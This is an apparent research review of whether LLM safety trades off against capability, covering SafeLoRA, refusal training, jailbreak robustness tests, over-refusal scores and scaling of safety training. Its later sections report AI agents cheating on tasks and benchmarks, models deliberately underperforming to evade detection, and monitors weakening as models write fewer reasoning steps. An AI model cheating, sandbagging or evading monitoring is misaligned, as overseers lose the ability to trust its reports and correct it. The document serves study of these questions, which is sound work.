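Methods that protect safety can reduce capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLoRA, which edits a model after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares the model's aligned and unaligned versions to find the directions associated with safety, then projects parts of the fine-tuning update onto those directions. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the most accurate version of SafeLoRA.

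| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful responses, ordinary | Harmful responses, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

In one case a small loss of accuracy halved the harmful responses, in another both measures improved, and in two others both got worse. The results would not vary this way if each gain in safety required a fixed loss of capability. The choice of settings also mattered. The safest version of Llama-3.1-8B reduced harmful responses in the mathematics case only a little further, to 2.5%, but its accuracy fell to 49.7%.

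Some apparent safety losses are measurement errors. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, the model often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, which was used to judge the responses, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

A September 2026 comparison reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse in three ways. The models imitated safe answers, imitated safe answers with written reasoning, or learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which is called preference optimisation. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were to spread refusal across many parts of the model, to add safety without reducing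 general ability, and to let developers correct refusals with small edits. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The last two rows look like the trade-off between robust refusal and over-refusal that the theorem allows, but robustness is not the only cause of over-refusal, because plain imitation led to even more of it while stopping far fewer attacks. Nguyen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on a model's own responses or prove that their three goals conflict. Two of the goals concern how refusal works inside the model, so a method could miss them without reducing the model's reasoning ability.

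### Average safety and the worst case

Before its safety training, Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to only 4% of plain requests, but the PAIR attack succeeded 92% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case, but most studies of repairs report averages over fixed lists of prompts. These studies are therefore better evidence that a model can still refuse plain requests after reasoning training than that a repaired model can withstand a determined attacker.

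Averaging over attacks has a similar effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the improved long reasoning had an average attack success rate of 6%. The rate was 0% for plain requests, 4% for persuasive rewording and 14% for PAIR, which an attacker free to choose would use.

A broader test of Beacon used four automated attacks on 300 harmful requests, and their average success rate was 1.33%. At least one attack could have worked on as many as 5.3% of the requests, if no two attacks succeeded on the same one. The average is surprisingly low, since all four models in the main comparison gave harmful responses to at least 3.2% of HarmBench prompts. Either the 300 requests were easier to refuse or the attacks did little to elicit harmful responses.

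Research on images gives a reason for caution about such low figures, because the "robust dataset" of Ilyas and colleagues looked much less protective once other researchers used stronger attacks. A demanding test of a repaired reasoning model would let attackers study the repair first, and would record how much compute they needed to defeat it.

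## Among released models, do capability and safety rise together?

If current models had reached the limit of an inherent trade-off, the most capable ones should tend to be the easiest to jailbreak or the most likely to refuse harmless requests. The opposite pattern would not rule out such a trade-off, because current models may still be far from the limit. Comparing released models can therefore show whether developers have had to give up safety for capability so far, but not whether they will have to later.

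### Capability explains little of jailbreak resistance

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attack. The attacks came from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to make models break their rules in many different situations. AISI measured how often a selection of these attacks worked across a range of harmful requests.

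Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, described the trend between capability and robustness as slightly positive, meaning that more capable models resisted attacks a little better. The relation was weak, with a straight line through the points accounting for only about 10% of the differences in robustness ($R^2=0.097$, a correlation of 0.31). A correlation of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level only with about 40 or more models, so the upward slope could be due to chance. But there is no sign of the clear downward slope that a binding trade-off should have produced.

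Developers' effort on safeguards made a much larger difference. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests to the same model. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI links such progress to extra layers of defence, such as new kinds of safety training and separate monitoring of conversations.

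The fortyfold difference comes from two models and one heavily defended subject, so it is not a typical improvement. Davies also reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Capability cannot explain that gap, because the model was the same in both cases. Its developer had put much more work into preventing biological misuse.

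AISI suggests that some subjects are also easier to defend because they have few harmless uses, so a developer can be strict without turning away many legitimate users. This fits the earlier argument that the conflict is sharpest when the text of a request does not reveal its purpose. Still, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

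### Scores that include over-refusal

A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, accounts for this in the Safety Index it introduced in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. It gives each model harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is the mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks.

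For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy. An inherent trade-off should be weakest for the requests that remain, because their purpose is usually clear. A model could score well on the index and still have no good way to answer the earlier question about bank encryption.

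A combined score can also hide a trade-off. Suppose a score counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that does each correctly 90% of the time scores 90. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 72% of harmless ones also scores 90. To test the theory, researchers need separate scores for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and disguised harmful requests.

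The test conditions could also create a link between capability and safety scores. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it means that only closed models can get help from filters, and some do. If the closed models are also more capable on average, the index will tend to rise with capability even if the models themselves are no better at judging requests.

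Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports separate results for different risks. The first two columns below give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the last gives the share of agentic tasks on which the model cheated.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
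| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra, OpenAI's flagship, did better than Sol on all three measures. The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what a binding trade-off would predict.

A low success rate per attempt can give a false impression of security, because attackers can try again. By the calculation used earlier for leaks, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra on biological weapons, and a 99.8% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are probably too high. But they show how a model can stop 97% of attempts and still fail against a persistent attacker, as every system AISI tested did.

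### Better-funded safeguards and external filters

Companies that build stronger models also tend to do more about safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. The grades cover both harms from current models and company practices such as risk assessment and governance.

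This pattern could hide a real trade-off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company's two models score 50 and 60 on a capability test, and attacks on them succeed 30% and 34% of the time. A second company spends more on safeguards. Its models score 80 and 90, and attacks on them succeed 5% and 9% of the time. Within each company, the more capable model is less safe, but across all four models, capability and attack success have a correlation of −0.89, so capability seems to improve safety. Comparisons within one model family, like those described earlier, avoid much of this problem.

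Safeguards differ widely even among leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four of them. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than 300 US dollars. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so developers could make the weaker models safer without inventing new defences.

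A new model can keep its predecessor's weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also by FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

External filters further complicate the comparison, because they are not part of the model whose capability researchers measure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the external biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every version with its full safeguards refused them.

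A test of the finished product would therefore have missed the model's loss of safety. Greater capability is an unlikely cause, because SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no clear jump. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without the filters. The loss of safety looks more like a fault in the model's training than a result of better reasoning.

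A model's refusals can even change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts of varying risk. Most results stayed about the same between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%. Whether that model seems to achieve its safety by over-refusing therefore depends on the test date.

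### How much safety training larger models need

Another way to look for a trade-off is to ask how much work it takes to make larger models safe. In October 2026, Canale proposed a formula for the effort needed to bring a particular risk $r$ down to a fixed target:

$$B_r(N)=a_r N^{\alpha_r},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a_r$ and $\alpha_r$ are constants to be measured. If effort means compute, an exponent $\alpha_r$ below 1 means that the effort grows more slowly than the model. His results for spam classifiers, described earlier, are one case. He also registered his second study, on Qwen2.5 models, in advance, and it covers several other risks.

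He counted how many training examples it took to reduce two of these risks to a set level. False answers on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, had to fall below 10%, and stated preferences for things like power and self-preservation had to fall below 5%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had to stay within two points of its starting value. The number of examples needed fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-1.05}$ for false answers and $N^{-0.52}$ for the risky preferences, so a model ten times larger needed about one eleventh as many examples for the first and less than a third as many for the second. Each example takes about ten times as much compute in the larger model, so the total compute stayed about the same for false answers and tripled for the preferences, in line with the exponent given earlier.

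The result for false answers is partly due to the models' different starting rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, which was already close to the target. Canale therefore repeated the analysis with a target of half each model's starting rate. Compute then grew as $N^{0.57}$, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, so it is no longer clear that larger models have a large advantage.

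The smallest model instead lost general knowledge during the training, so it reached the targets in only one of its six runs for these two risks. In a repeat with Qwen3 models, the smallest never reached either target. The larger models usually reached both while keeping their knowledge. A trade-off caused by limited resources should produce this pattern, because safety training would make a small model lose abilities that a larger one can keep.

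For sycophancy, the results do not settle whether the effort grows more slowly than model size. A single run suggested that the effort rises sharply at 72 billion parameters, but two more runs did not show the rise. With all three runs, the estimated exponent is 0.83, and the interval used to judge the question runs from 0.52 to 1.15.

These experiments used questions with two possible answers and did not test whether models refuse harmful requests. Canale also warns against extrapolating from small models, because the total effort is a sum over many risks, and the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. In an invented example, a risk with an exponent of 1.2 takes up 1% of the effort in a small model, and a risk with an exponent of 0.5 takes up the other 99%. In a model 10,000 times larger, the first risk would take up 86%.

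### Does the tax disappear in wider models?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, May 2026) studies 63 base models, which are language models that have not yet had chat or safety training. It compares their scores on TruthfulQA with their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most sensible way to continue a text. Larger Pythia models scored higher on HellaSwag but lower on TruthfulQA, and the correlation between the two scores across the eight Pythia models was −0.989. Amin calls this conflict the "alignment tax".

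According to Amin, the conflict disappears when one accounts for a model's width, the number of values used to represent each token between layers. Amin divides every score by the ratio of the model's width to 512, the width of the smallest Pythia model. The correlation then becomes +0.963 for Pythia and strongly positive for four other families.

An example with invented scores shows that the division can produce this result by itself:

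| Width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag, divided | TruthfulQA, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 50 | 22 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The original scores have a correlation of exactly −1, because one rises steadily as the other falls. After the division, the correlation is +0.99, because the widths in the denominator grow much faster than the scores change, which makes both columns fall from top to bottom. The correlation after division would also be 0.99 if every model had scored 25 on TruthfulQA, although the scores would contain no information about truthfulness. The divided scores do not measure ability either, since the best model on HellaSwag has the lowest score after division.

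Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a false positive correlation, and offers other evidence that width matters. It comes from the final step, in which the model turns its internal activity into words. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this step reduced a measure of similarity between the activity for reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts from 0.725 to 0.639. A wider final step raised it to 0.805. But similar internal activity does not mean that the model answers either kind of question correctly. In the model with 410 million parameters, where the two test scores still conflict, the normal final step made the activity more similar, so that step cannot cause the conflict there.

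The unadjusted scores are more informative. In many families, truthfulness falls as small models grow, then rises again in larger ones. Amin puts the turning point at about 3.5 billion parameters for the Pythia family, 0.12 billion for OPT and 7 billion for Falcon. Qwen3 shows no conflict between capability and truthfulness at any size tested. Amin credits better training data but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed. A conflict that depends so much on size and training is unlikely to be inherent in the task. But these tests measure misconceptions in base models, so they are weak evidence of whether a reasoning model will refuse a harmful request.

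Amin also reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a programming test and scores on GPQA among 34 recent models from ten companies. Both tests measure capability, so the correlation is not evidence about safety.

### Different kinds of safety move in different directions

Different parts of safety can change in opposite directions within one family of models. Canale cites a study of Qwen2.5 models that work with images. From the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter model, the use of language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. In his own experiments, training against false answers reduced risky preferences by 16 points on average, and training against risky preferences reduced false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either.

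Oversight may be getting harder. AISI tested two ways of detecting models that deliberately do badly on a test, one using the text they write and the other using their internal activity. With small models, the text-based method became less accurate as the tasks got harder, while the method based on internal activity still worked well. With a larger model on a more complex task, both became less accurate. AISI warns that more capable models may solve harder problems while writing down fewer of their steps, which would leave less text to monitor.

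Cheating seems to be declining, at least at some companies. In Gray Swan's test of 20 models, agents had to complete ordinary tasks that they could also pass dishonestly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. How often a model cheats seems to depend a great deal on its developer, as it does for jailbreaks.

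Other tests are less favourable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 leading models on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 and found that all but one had cheated. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more.

Cheating can also distort the comparison between capability and safety. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. A model that cheats therefore looks more capable and less safe, which can look like a trade-off. Conversely, Canale cites earlier research which found that scores on many safety tests closely follow general capability, so a more capable model can look safer even if it is no more willing to refuse.
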